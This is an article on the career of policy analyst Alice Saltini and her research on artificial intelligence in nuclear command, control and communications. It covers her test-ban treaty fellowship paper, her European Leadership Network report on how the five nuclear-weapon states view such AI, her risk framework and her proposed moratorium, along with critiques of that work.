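# Alice Saltini: Career and Published Work on AI and Nuclear Weapons

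## Education and first posts in nuclear nonproliferation

Alice Saltini is an Italian policy analyst who studies the effects of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that states use to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders. The *Alice Saltini* page of the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European think tank, lists her main post as Senior Research Lead at the Rhode Island School of Design. She is also a non-resident expert on AI at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research centre, and a research fellow at the University of Pisa. Her main publication is a 2023 report, written at the ELN, on how the five recognised nuclear-weapon states view AI in nuclear command. It also contains the beginnings of a general framework for assessing AI-related nuclear risk.

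Saltini came to the subject from a background in Russia and arms control, and her biographies list no technical degree. She holds a master's degree in Russian studies and a postgraduate certificate in nonproliferation studies, the field concerned with stopping the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. She earned the certificate at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in Monterey, California, where she had a full merit scholarship, according to the European Leadership Network (ELN). It is unclear where she took the master's. Her biographies on the ELN and James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies sites list both qualifications in one sentence that ends with Middlebury's name, which could mean that she earned both there. An earlier biography on the CTBTO Youth Group site has a comma after "Russian studies", which weakly suggests that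 she took the master's elsewhere. None of these biographies gives a date for either qualification.

Before ELN she held two junior posts, also undated, and it is unclear which came first. In one, she was a research assistant at CNS, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. CNS staff research arms control and proliferation. Hanna Notte, for example, works on Russian foreign policy and on arms control in the Middle East, according to her institute profile. CNS also tries to bring students into the field, including through an initiative for women undergraduates mentioned in another staff profile. Saltini's biographies do not describe her own research there.

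### The test-ban treaty

The other post was an internship in the External Relations, Protocol and International Cooperation Section of the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The commission, established in 1996, promotes the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and builds the International Monitoring System, a network of stations for detecting violations.

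The name includes "preparatory" because the treaty has never entered into force. It must first be ratified by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which had nuclear power or research reactors as the negotiations were ending. In mid-2023, eight of them had not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it revoked its ratification later that year. The European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks thought this might encourage other states to reconsider testing. Monitoring has continued despite the missing ratifications.

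Saltini returned to work on the treaty in 2022 as a research fellow. The CTBTO had started the fellowship a year earlier with the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS), a non-governmental think tank in Moscow, to give young scholars contacts in the field and a first publication. The fellowship still runs, and the CTBTO published another collection of fellows' papers in May 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). China helped pay for the collections.

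The timetable, CTBTO Youth Group's *CYG-CENESS Research Fellowship Course* (2022), runs from 24 August to 19 December and lists ten online lectures, including ones on the history of testing, the monitoring system and the detection of North Korea's tests. The session closest to Saltini's later work covered the five nuclear-weapon states and the treaty. Its scheduled speakers included a former US under secretary of state, a former Chinese ambassador, the former head of Russia's delegation to the test-ban negotiations, and analysts from think tanks in London and Paris. Saltini used a similar format a year later, when her ELN project brought together experts from the same five countries.

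Saltini wrote her fellowship paper with Ian Fleming Zhou, and it appeared in the collection that CTBTO (2023) published in August 2023. By then, 178 of 196 states had ratified the treaty. Eight of the remaining 18 were Annex 2 states, which get nearly all the attention. Saltini and Zhou investigated why the other ten, whose ratification is not legally required for the treaty to enter into force, had not ratified it.

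These governments publish very little about their positions, so the two authors interviewed diplomats and outside experts. They found a mixed bag of reasons:

- In Yemen and Syria, war and instability keep the treaty off the agenda without anyone necessarily opposing it.
- Saudi Arabia worries about Iran's nuclear programme and Israel's weapons.
- Bhutan voted against the treaty text in 1996, in line with India, which had wanted a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within a fixed time.
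- Mauritius arguably stays out over its claim to the Chagos Archipelago, where the island of Diego Garcia hosts a US base.

Practical obstacles may matter just as much. Some of these states have tiny diplomatic missions, or none in Vienna, and do not answer letters. Some cannot find a lawyer who knows how to take a treaty through ratification. The CTBTO also focused mostly on the Annex 2 states for years, until it changed its strategy in 2021. The authors credit that change with a wave of new ratifications.

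It is hard to judge how far these explanations hold. For Mauritius, Saltini and Zhou rely on one anonymous expert and some public statements, and they hedge accordingly. They also cite exceptions that count against instability as a full explanation. Sri Lanka ratified in July 2023, the year after mass protests, and Somalia's foreign minister promised to sign during war and drought. Saltini and Zhou take this as a reason to keep calling on governments that look hopeless, which seems right.

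Their recommendations are more uneven. They wanted the CTBTO to show these countries how they could use the monitoring data, from tsunami warnings to spotting illegal mining. But they acknowledge that a state gets the data once it signs, so the offer encourages states to sign much more than it encourages them to ratify. They also suggested appealing to religious and social values, such as Bhutan's philosophy of Gross National Happiness, and working more through youth groups and other civil society networks.

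Neither the paper nor her profile on the CTBTO Youth Group site mentions AI. The profile lists her interests as arms control, disarmament diplomacy, relations between Russia and the West, and new ways to win ratifications from the Annex 2 holdouts. Another fellow in the same year, Lucia Madero Murillo, did list AI in nuclear weapons. By then Saltini was research coordinator at ELN and a regional coordinator of the Youth Group, the CTBTO's network for students and young professionals.

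She had also founded Young Pugwash Italy, the national branch of an international student network on science and ethics. At an event in October 2022, she described its aim as promoting the ethical use of science and new technologies (Istituto Affari Internazionali, 2022). This was about as close as her work came to AI that year. Her ELN report on AI came out in November 2023, three months after the test-ban paper.

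### The five states and their command systems

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats also call them the P5 because they are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other parties to the treaty agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the P5 accept a duty under Article VI to pursue disarmament. Much of the disagreement among the parties is about whether the P5 have done so. The parties debate this at periodic Review Conferences, which Preparatory Committees prepare. The P5 does not include India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal.

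Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) describes three NC3 functions where AI might be used or already is.

Early warning is the first step. Radar, sonar and infrared sensors in space, on land, in the air and at sea have to detect a launch, raise the warning and identify the type of attack. Communication systems carry the warning up to the leadership and the orders back down, and they have to survive physical attack and hacking. In between, decision support systems process the incoming signals, suggest courses of action and offer targets to the people who must choose.

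NC3 has no clear boundary. Software that analyses satellite images for signs of launch preparations may fall outside it and still influence what a president believes in a crisis. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) warns that such systems can affect escalation even if a state keeps AI out of NC3 itself. She adds that each state builds its NC3 around its own doctrine and weapons, and keeps most of the details classified. Outside accounts of NC3, including hers, are therefore approximate.

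### From rules to deep learning

Both Cold War superpowers automated parts of this chain. They used rule-based AI, software that follows if-then rules written by people, to help plan the logistics of launch orders and to help target and guide missiles. Both countries also automated early warning to some extent, so that radar data would reach the leadership sooner and officials would have more time to consider whether to retaliate. The machines mostly supplied information, and officers in the chain of command judged whether an attack was under way.

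Rule-based AI works well with predictable inputs but badly with cases its programmers did not foresee. A rule that identifies missile launches by a certain heat signature will also flag anything else with the same signature. In the best-known case, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, which nobody had programmed the software to consider.

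According to Saltini, both governments learned from false alarms that people had to verify the data and make the final launch decision. They generally saw automated command as workable only if the human decision-makers were physically unable to judge or act.

Machine learning removes the need for most hand-written rules. Developers supply data, and the software finds correlations in it. Early versions could handle only narrow problems. Deep learning, which is behind most recent progress, uses many layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons, and the largest models have billions or trillions of these adjustable values.

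Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are deep networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most use a design called the transformer. Its attention mechanism lets the model give more weight to the relevant parts of the input, and developers can train it at a very large scale because much of the computation runs in parallel. The trained model can perform many different tasks, including ones that no programmer could have written rules for.

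The drawback of deep networks is that nobody can fully explain how they get from input to output. After a false alarm in a rule-based system, an engineer can find the rule that caused it and rewrite it, but a deep network has no such rule. It can also hallucinate, or present a false output with confidence. For example, a chatbot may make up a historical event, or a vision model may identify an object that is not in the image. In early warning, that object could be a missile. Cold War systems also reported missiles that did not exist, but a deep network's error is harder to trace, especially in the few minutes an officer might have.

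Saltini's 2025 brief makes the questionable claim that techniques for making a model's reasoning transparent, such as mechanistic interpretability, reduce its performance. That can be true of models that developers deliberately keep simple enough to read. But mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of an existing network, which does not make the network perform worse. It explains only part of what a large model does, so the implication for nuclear command is much the same, since an officer still cannot get a full account of why the model raised an alarm.

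NC3 systems already contain rule-based AI. States have modernised these systems since the Cold War, and in her 2023 report Saltini acknowledges that they could now also include machine-learning algorithms of unknown types.

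## Research at the European Leadership Network, 2023 to 2024

ELN has a network of more than 300 past, present and future European leaders. Part of its nuclear work is getting people from rival or secretive states to talk. One recent project covered fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against the use of nuclear weapons. ELN held "track 1.5" meetings, which include both officials and outside experts, in London and Paris, and consulted Russian experts online (European Leadership Network, 2025).

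It is unclear when Saltini joined the European Leadership Network (ELN), but she was probably its research coordinator by the end of her 2022 fellowship. She was writing for ELN about AI in nuclear decisions by 28 July 2023, the date of a commentary cited in her main report. She was still research coordinator in March 2024. By April, ELN listed her as a policy fellow, and according to her CNS profile she led projects on AI and nuclear weapons in that role. She had left by February 2025, when ELN called her a former fellow.

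### The project behind the P5 report

The report came out of an ELN project called "Examining the impact of artificial intelligence on strategic stability: European and P5 perspectives". The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance paid for it. The same bureau sponsored the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of similar risks published nine months earlier.

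One of the five governments under study was therefore funding the research. There is no obvious sign that this slanted the findings, but the United States is the only one of the five without its own literature review. Saltini covered it herself from public documents, which was reasonable because most of the existing literature on AI and NC3 was about the United States.

ELN commissioned reviews on the other four:

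- **China:** Fei Su, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Jingdong Yuan wrote the review, Su and Yuan's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023).
- **Russia:** The author was Oleg Shakirov, according to a reading list by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.
- **France:** ELN's site names no author for the European Leadership Network's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations later presented the French perspective in public, so she probably wrote it.
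- **United Kingdom:** Saltini wrote this one.

The review authors presented their findings at a first workshop, where participants looked for common ground among the five states. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector, including experts from all five countries, attended a second workshop. They took part in two tabletop exercises and worked on recommendations, including a risk framework and a moratorium on high-risk models. The discussions were confidential.

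Saltini thanks Oliver Meier, Rishi Paul and Graham Stacey for their guidance, and Jane Kinninmont, Wyatt Hoffman and Wilfred Wan, among others, for comments on early drafts. Hoffman had co-written a study on AI and military decisions earlier that year. Saltini cites it in support of one of her main worries, which is that fear of falling behind a rival could push a state to adopt AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

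### Where each state sees a use for AI

Saltini sorted the literature by function and by type of source. The table below is a condensed version of hers. "Official" means she found a relevant official source, "experts" means she found only non-official sources, and "both" means she found both kinds.

| Function | US | UK | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | both | experts | both | both | experts |
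| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | both | both | both | experts | experts |
| Decision support, command and control | both | both | official | both | experts |
| Targeting and delivery | both | both | both | both | experts |
| Secure communication | both | experts | official | experts | experts |

The Russian column has no official sources, but Russian experts are unusually concrete. They describe AI already in use to guard sites and patrol routes and to support day-to-day decisions. They also discuss future uses in planning retaliation and possibly in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. Chinese experts write about predicting where an enemy will deploy nuclear weapons, and American experts are interested in faster warnings and faster dissemination of orders.

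The official entries are weaker evidence than they look. China's entry for early warning is a call for better strategic early warning, and the American one is a need for better tactical warning and attack assessment, but neither mentions AI, at least in Saltini's summary. British and French officials hardly discuss AI in nuclear weapons, so their entries mostly reflect what they want from military AI in general. In China, the distinction between official and expert views is also unclear, because the experts on protecting communications include authors from the People's Liberation Army.

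The country reviews help explain the official silence. French officials consider the technology too immature to address seriously in doctrine. French debate about deterrence is also traditionally conservative, so raising AI can look like a departure from the settled balance. French officials are mainly concerned that other nuclear states will rely on AI too much or use it unethically.

For *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Shakirov drew on military journals for the running of nuclear forces and on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. Russia's military and international relations communities only occasionally overlap, and he thought that even Russians discussing the subject among themselves lacked a common language. He proposed adding AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 already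 share. He also proposed "fear-mapping", in which states list their worst fears about AI in nuclear command and work out how to avoid each one. Saltini took up fear-mapping in her own recommendations.

### What the five accept and where they differ

Saltini found that all five states consider AI valuable for surveillance, early warning, decision support and resilient communications, but none accepts full automation of nuclear decisions. All five recognise that operators may put too much trust in AI that is working from bad or poisoned data, and each worries that an adversary will adopt advanced models first.

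This last agreement is the most important, but the evidence for it is uneven. The United States, Britain and France have publicly committed to human involvement. For China, Saltini relied on an informal consensus among scholars, policy experts and some military officers that AI will not replace people in strategic decisions. Official Chinese statements up to then supported human control over weapon systems but did not specify nuclear ones. In 2021, for example, China argued at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems" (SIPRI 2026). Russia was even less transparent. Russian sources value human judgement but disagree about how much control people should keep, and what kind.

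Even a firm promise to keep a human in the loop does not prevent software from shaping a launch decision. A president may personally approve a launch after software has chosen which sensor readings to show, judged the attack to be real and ranked the responses. Saltini notes that the P5 have hardly debated AI in auxiliary systems, which are not directly linked to command and control. Shakirov recommended that states study how such systems could affect the critical ones.

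She also expected doctrine to influence how each state uses AI. Because China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, it would want AI mainly to detect a first strike, protect its forces and deliver a counterattack. The other four do not rule out first use, so they might also want faster decision support for a limited strike. Russia, which treated an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for nuclear use, would care especially about keeping those systems working after an attack. Britain always has at least one ballistic missile submarine on patrol and would want secure links to it. France wants its forces to be able to operate without AI in extreme situations.

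Most of this is inferred from doctrine, and Saltini presents it that way. The inferences differ less between the five states than one might hope, because they suggest that nearly all five want better early warning, whatever their doctrine. The inference about China is less certain because analysts doubt that its no-first-use policy will last. Some also suspect that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing back on a signal of an incoming attack, before the missiles land.

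The differences in transparency are better documented. The United States publishes the most, including a January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. Britain is fairly open about defence planning but says almost nothing about AI in its nuclear strategy, and in France only a few independent analysts discuss how AI relates to nuclear strategy. Outsiders must infer the Chinese and Russian positions from hints in official documents, remarks by senior officials and wider technological trends. Some apparent disagreements between states in Saltini's comparison may therefore reflect only differences in how much they publish.

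Relations between the armed forces and industry differ too. The United States and China both rely on their large technology sectors, but China deliberately merges civilian and military innovation. The Russian state runs military development itself and can keep funding it while sanctions and the loss of skilled workers hurt the commercial AI sector.

### The British review

Saltini's contribution to the four reviews, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), describes the gap between officials and experts in more detail. The Ministry of Defence published an AI strategy and a policy paper on responsible use in June 2022. Both acknowledge risks such as bias, unpredictability and automation bias, but give more weight to the advantages, including faster analysis and better-informed decisions. They contain little on nuclear weapons beyond a promise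 of human political control at all times.

The ministry's promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This rules out giving AI the final decision but leaves open its use in almost every step before that. Saltini criticised the strategy for not explaining how AI in nuclear decision-making might lead to inadvertent escalation. The government has been no more forthcoming since. In a written answer of February 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the defence minister Lord Coaker repeated that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use and declined to discuss command and control in detail.

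British experts have written much more, though Saltini found that a small group dominates the discussion. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argues that AI in early warning could shorten the time for decisions and speed up escalation. Mark Fitzpatrick argues nearly the opposite, that better information flow could give leaders more time to respond. Both could be right, depending on whether governments use the minutes they save to deliberate or to act sooner. British experts did not expect AI to change NC3 much in the short term, because they considered machine learning too unpredictable for such a safety-critical system. They were judging the models of 2023 and earlier. Saltini also described the risk of premature deployment, which has become more pressing as models have improved.

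In June 2023, a House of Lords committee set up that January to examine AI in weapon systems heard from experts on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But most of the public debate was about autonomous conventional weapons, for which the UK government preferred codes of conduct to a binding treaty. Saltini suggested that the government reconsider, because she thought only legally binding rules could stop states from giving machines a dangerous degree of autonomy.

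She also recommended more British research on interpretability and wrote that current work on it showed significant promise. In the P5 report, published the same day, she wrote that such research had not produced considerable results. The two statements are compatible, but they give quite different impressions of how soon officers might be able to check a model's reasoning.

### The tabletop exercises

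In the two exercises, participants worked through crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. The aim was to explore what could lead to escalation or de-escalation. Saltini reports five observations.

The first concerns information overload. AI adds to the data that leaders must absorb, and in a crisis they may go back to simpler inputs. Many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both early warning and data analysis. The second concerns confirmation bias. Leaders seemed more likely to trust AI advice that agreed with their existing beliefs. An aggressive leader might welcome a recommendation to escalate that a cautious one would ignore.

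Her third observation is that participants, especially younger ones, showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. She suggests that familiarity with the technology might explain this. The finding is in slight tension with the widespread preference for traditional systems, although both could easily be true of a mixed group.

The remaining two are closer to advice. Participants often wanted to understand the logic behind an AI output, because the system's reliability may become clear only after a crisis. They also wanted separate early-warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data sources. Otherwise a single error could produce two warnings that seem to confirm each other.

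These findings are hard to weigh because Saltini gives no number of participants, no ages and no count of how often anyone chose or rejected AI, so "many" could mean six people or thirty. The age difference could also come from rank, profession or nationality, since younger participants may have had different jobs from older ones. The participants were not real leaders with minutes to decide, and they had come to a workshop about the dangers of AI, which may have made them warier than usual.

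Exercises like these are still useful for finding ways things could go wrong. Without running one, an analyst might predict automation bias but miss that officers could also ignore an expensive new system. To learn how common either reaction is, researchers would need many more participants, randomly assigned to crises with and without AI advice.

Workshop participants complained that the arms control community was generally confused about what AI is and how its various types might affect NC3. Saltini found the same confusion in the five countries' internal debates. The French review recommended bringing data scientists and nuclear experts together, because misunderstandings about AI can lead to bad strategic analysis.

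### The Vienna panel

ELN presented the findings on 21 March 2024 at a public event with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The centre's director, Elena Sokova, moderated, and the speakers were Saltini, Su, Fayet and Shakirov, according to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024).

Saltini said that advanced models are unreliable, opaque, vulnerable to cyberattack and hard to align with given goals and values. She accepted that technical progress could solve some of these problems but warned that it could also create new ones. She also presented the British position.

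Su described a surge since 2017 in Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command, and worries about accuracy, miscalculation and misuse by non-state actors. In 2026, SIPRI reported similar worries among Chinese experts, including that AI could weaken deterrence and intensify arms races. Su also wrote that the P5 had no benchmarks for which uses of AI are acceptable and which a rival might see as escalation.

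Fayet reported that French think tanks agreed France should not pursue AI in its NC3. That left the question of how France should protect its deterrent if adversaries did. She was particularly concerned about launch on warning and about AI making nuclear forces easier to detect. Shakirov argued that one cannot separate the technology from geopolitics, and he wanted the P5 to also discuss conventional AI-enabled weapons that might threaten NC3.

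All four agreed that the P5 share an understanding that full automation in NC3 is inconceivable but interpret "human in the loop" differently. None of the four spoke for a government, so their agreement is good evidence of what specialists believe about the five states but weaker evidence of what those states would do under pressure.

In the discussion afterwards, some participants pointed out that any map of AI risks describes them only at the time it is made. Saltini replied that her risk metrics could apply to future AI technologies as well as current ones. This is a fair defence of the method, but someone would still have to repeat the assessment for every new model and every new use.

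## The 2023 risk framework and the call for a moratorium

Saltini made her main policy proposal shortly before the P5 report. In her commentary *To Avoid Nuclear Instability*, which ELN published on 28 July 2023, she asked nuclear-armed states to stop putting neural networks into NC3 and to start discussing this at that year's session of the NPT Preparatory Committee.

The commentary opens with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. For four years the United States has relied on a deep-learning system to detect missile launches. Its developers trained it on synthetic (artificially generated) data, and it has correctly detected every test launch. One day it reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator assesses the warning but has no time to verify it, and the United States launches a counterattack. The warning turns out to be false. Some people later blame an unusual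 mix of a submarine drill and odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody can establish the cause.

A human was in the loop throughout. The operator trusted the system because it had detected every test launch. This was the wrong kind of evidence, because it shows that the system rarely misses missiles but not how often it reports missiles that do not exist. Saltini does not make this point herself, but it supports her argument.

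Saltini raises four technical objections to neural networks in NC3: opacity, hallucination, vulnerability to cyberattack, and a shortage of real training data. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the model learns false patterns (data poisoning), or exploit flaws in a finished model to make it misidentify its inputs (evasion). She writes that a single tampered data point can compromise a system, which is probably true only in special cases. Real data is scarce because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to generate most of their examples, and the model would learn any mistakes in them.

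She wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to join the halt. Because some were already reluctant to discuss arms control, she thought the P5 should at least begin. They could build on a paragraph in the draft final document of the 2022 NPT Review Conference, which committed them to more regular dialogue on emerging technologies, including with states without nuclear weapons. No NPT member had objected to that paragraph.

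Her precedent was the moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States began in 1992. It pushed American weapons scientists towards computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion, which made it easier for the United States to support the test-ban treaty, Saltini's previous subject. The comparison holds in one respect, since states could keep using rule-based software in NC3 just as the weapons laboratories could use simulations. A moratorium on neural networks would be harder to verify, however, because a neural network in a command bunker produces nothing like the ground tremors that let distant monitoring stations detect a nuclear explosion.

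### How the framework works

The commentary treated neural networks in NC3 as a single problem. In the November report, Saltini distinguished between models and between uses, so that states could work out which combinations to halt. She presented the framework as an initial concept for the P5 to develop. She designed it for current deep-learning models, but it should also fit future designs with similar weaknesses.

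One half of the framework is technological risk, which comes from the model itself. It has five factors:

- Transparency is how far people can understand the way the model reaches its conclusions.
- Generalisability is how well it adapts to different tasks, domains and methods.
- Performance is how well it does those tasks, as measured by benchmarks.
- Scalability is how well it maintains or improves its performance with more data or computing power.
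- Reliability covers its tendency to hallucinate, its vulnerability to cyberattack and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and how far people can control it.

The other half is integration risk, which depends on where in NC3 a state uses the model and how much the model does without supervision. Saltini sorts the uses into four levels of impact.

| Impact | Her examples |
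|---|---|
| Low | monitoring system health, optimising communication paths, training |
| Moderate | analysing sensor data, improving cyber defences, logistics |
| High | suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying pre-launch activities, identifying targets |
| Very high | autonomous retaliation |

There are three levels of autonomy. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system does more but leaves crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous one decides and acts without them.

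Saltini includes good performance in her list of risk factors because models bring new risks as they grow and improve. Developers have made models more capable and versatile largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, and a network with more adjustable values is harder to interpret. A versatile model can also fail in more ways than its developers thought to test. And as a system's record improves, people check it less and give it more important jobs, as in the Taiwan story.

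I would not push this as far as she does, though.

Saltini writes that reliability risks grow in proportion to technological risk, but she gives no measurements, and reliability is one of her five technological factors. A better model may well hallucinate less on any given task, but the total danger can still rise if officers rely on it for more tasks. Anyone who turns the list into scores will have to decide whether better performance raises or lowers the risk score, since an early-warning model that performs badly is not safe.

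### Message routes and satellite images

One of Saltini's examples shows why it matters how an AI system is used. In it, a state uses a deep neural network to choose the best paths for messages through its communication links. The network is opaque, but engineers can see whether the messages arrive and how quickly, so they have less need to know why it chose a path. She puts this use at the lowest level of impact.

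A state might use a vision model to analyse satellite images. The model does only one kind of task, so it scores much lower on generalisability than a large language model. But it is also opaque, and if it hallucinates, it may report launch preparations that are not happening. In a crisis, that report could reach the leadership before anyone finds the error. Saltini therefore rates the risk as high, though far more versatile models worry her most.

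The impact levels need more work. Satellite analysis could count as analysing sensor data, which she rates as moderate impact, or as identifying pre-launch activities, which she rates as high. Her examples do not include detecting missiles in flight, which is what the system in her Taiwan story does. A government that wanted such a system could plausibly classify it as sensor data analysis. Message routing may belong at a higher level, because losing a link in a crisis could cut leaders off from their forces. Autonomous retaliation, her only very high-impact example, already implies full autonomy, so the two scales overlap.

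The scales are also ordinal, so they rank uses without showing how far apart they are. Saltini provides no weights or scores and leaves the scoring system to later work, including her own 2025 revision. Four levels of impact and three of autonomy make 12 combinations, which form 66 pairs. In 48 of those pairs, one combination is higher on at least one scale and no lower on the other, so it is clearly riskier. In the remaining 18, one combination is higher on impact and the other is higher on autonomy. For example, the framework does not show whether a fully autonomous logistics system is riskier than light automation in identifying targets. The technological factors add many more such conflicts. These conflicts are acceptable in a checklist, but a moratorium must specify which uses it bans.

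### What the moratorium would cover, and for how long

The report gives more than one scope for the moratorium. In the executive summary, it covers high-risk models anywhere in NC3. In the recommendations, it covers cutting-edge deep-learning models, particularly large language models, but only in the areas with the highest integration risks, and a paragraph later it covers all of NC3 again. At the Vienna panel in March 2024, Saltini spoke of "critical NC3 functions", according to VCDNP.

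A halt across all of NC3 would stop a state from using a language model to train its staff, which she rates as low impact, while a halt on very high-impact uses alone would ban autonomous retaliation, which none of the five states publicly wants. The moratorium would matter most if it also covered uses she rates as high-impact, such as suggesting courses of action in a crisis. That version would also be the hardest to negotiate, because all five states see value in AI for decision support.

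It is just as unclear when the halt would end. In the report's text, it lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks have been solved. In ELN's web summary of Saltini's report, it lasts until states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. In Vienna, she added that states should rigorously evaluate the framework before the halt ends.

Diplomats could conceivably agree on a framework within a few years, but researchers may never achieve full interpretability, and engineers can reduce hallucinations and cyber vulnerabilities but probably not eliminate them. The report's text therefore amounts to an indefinite ban, while ELN's summary describes a pause. The July commentary gives several conditions for ending the moratorium. The most workable seems to be lifting it once there are robust criteria for deployment, or once interpretability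 and reliability have substantially improved, though governments would still have to agree on what counts as substantial.

### Checking compliance

Saltini says little about verification, beyond listing it among the subjects that states could discuss during the pause. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for SIPRI, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) explain that verification is hard because AI does not necessarily change the physical signature of a weapon system. Inspectors may therefore be unable to tell whether a state is using AI, let alone how much it influenced a decision. They would need a level of access to nuclear systems that the three authors consider practically impossible, even between cooperating states.

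The same problem affects another of Saltini's recommendations, a central laboratory where countries would jointly red-team their AI applications (attack them to find weaknesses). A useful test would need the real model and realistic data, which nuclear states keep secret. Su and colleagues add that non-proliferation duties under the NPT limit how far states can cooperate on such matters. They expect any auditing of nuclear data to stay within one country, or at most between close partners such as Britain and the United States.

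A moratorium would thus have to begin as a political promise. States might keep it out of self-interest, since an early-warning system that falsely detects missiles endangers its owner too. But Saltini attributes premature adoption to fear that a rival will get ahead, and an unverifiable promise does little to calm that fear. Reports on national policy, exchanges of test results and hotlines for AI incidents could help somewhat. Su and colleagues favour confidence-building measures of this sort, followed by formal agreements.

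### The other recommendations

Saltini also made several recommendations that would require less of governments. The P5 would use their national reports to NPT meetings to describe their plans for managing AI risk, and would share their methods for making systems reliable. NPT members would hold sessions with companies and academics, and could draw on the advisory body on AI that the UN secretary-general had announced in October 2023. She suggested that the UN's disarmament office or its disarmament research institute collate the results of fear-mapping.

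For models below the high-risk threshold, she wanted the P5 to commit jointly to keeping a human in the loop for any launch decision. She also proposed separate US talks with China and Russia. Officials would discuss human control and over-reliance on automation, while non-official experts would work on practical oversight and testing procedures.

Governments have made more progress on human control than on a moratorium. Saltini had suggested bringing up her proposed moratorium at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The summit instead produced a non-binding call for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, as Su and colleagues recount. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over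 the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared P5 commitment.

Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states are rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

### Rand's objection to AI talks in nuclear forums

Saltini kept presenting her work around NPT meetings. On the first day of the July 2024 Preparatory Committee in Geneva, she described what was known about AI in NC3 at a side event for about 80 people, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the German peace research institute IFSH. Many participants at the Geneva meeting wanted more dialogue on AI, and some hoped it would revive nuclear diplomacy.

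Lindsay Rand, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, thought this could backfire. *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024) responds to the general enthusiasm in Geneva and does not name Saltini, but its argument applies directly to Saltini's plan to start with the NPT.

Rand worries most about linkage, where a state refuses to discuss one issue until it gets a concession on another. Russia has already refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. If states add AI to the NPT agenda, one might refuse to discuss its command systems until a rival cuts certain missiles, which would make both problems harder to solve. Vague talk about revolutionary AI could also contribute to an arms race.

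Rand would rather create a separate forum with technical experts, modelled on the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, and pass its findings to nuclear diplomats later. The forum would start with narrow subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification, before taking up AI in nuclear command. Rand admits that the UN group has itself failed to agree on definitions.

Saltini's framework answers the complaint about vagueness well because it breaks "AI in NC3" into particular models, uses and degrees of autonomy. This is close to the shared vocabulary and evaluation standards that Rand wants. The framework also helps explain why satellite analysis is an easier subject in treaty verification than in nuclear warning. The model may be similar, but an error in verification would probably lead to a diplomatic dispute, with time to check the image again. Her proposals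 for technical talks between non-official experts and for involving companies also fit Rand's advice.

Saltini has no comparable answer to linkage. Even with a precise agenda, a government can make progress on AI conditional on other issues, and Su and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was already becoming entangled in other nuclear disputes. They also see the absence of the four other nuclear-armed states as a weakness of NPT forums. The P5 may fear that any limits agreed there would put them at a disadvantage against those four. The nine-state moratorium Saltini prefers would address this in principle, but it cannot be achieved through the NPT.

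Rand seems right about where formal negotiations should begin, though avoiding nuclear command for long would leave the most dangerous uses undiscussed. Other venues are slowly appearing. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that UN members held a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. It was outside the NPT, but it was far broader than the focused talks Rand had in mind.

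### Who has used the report

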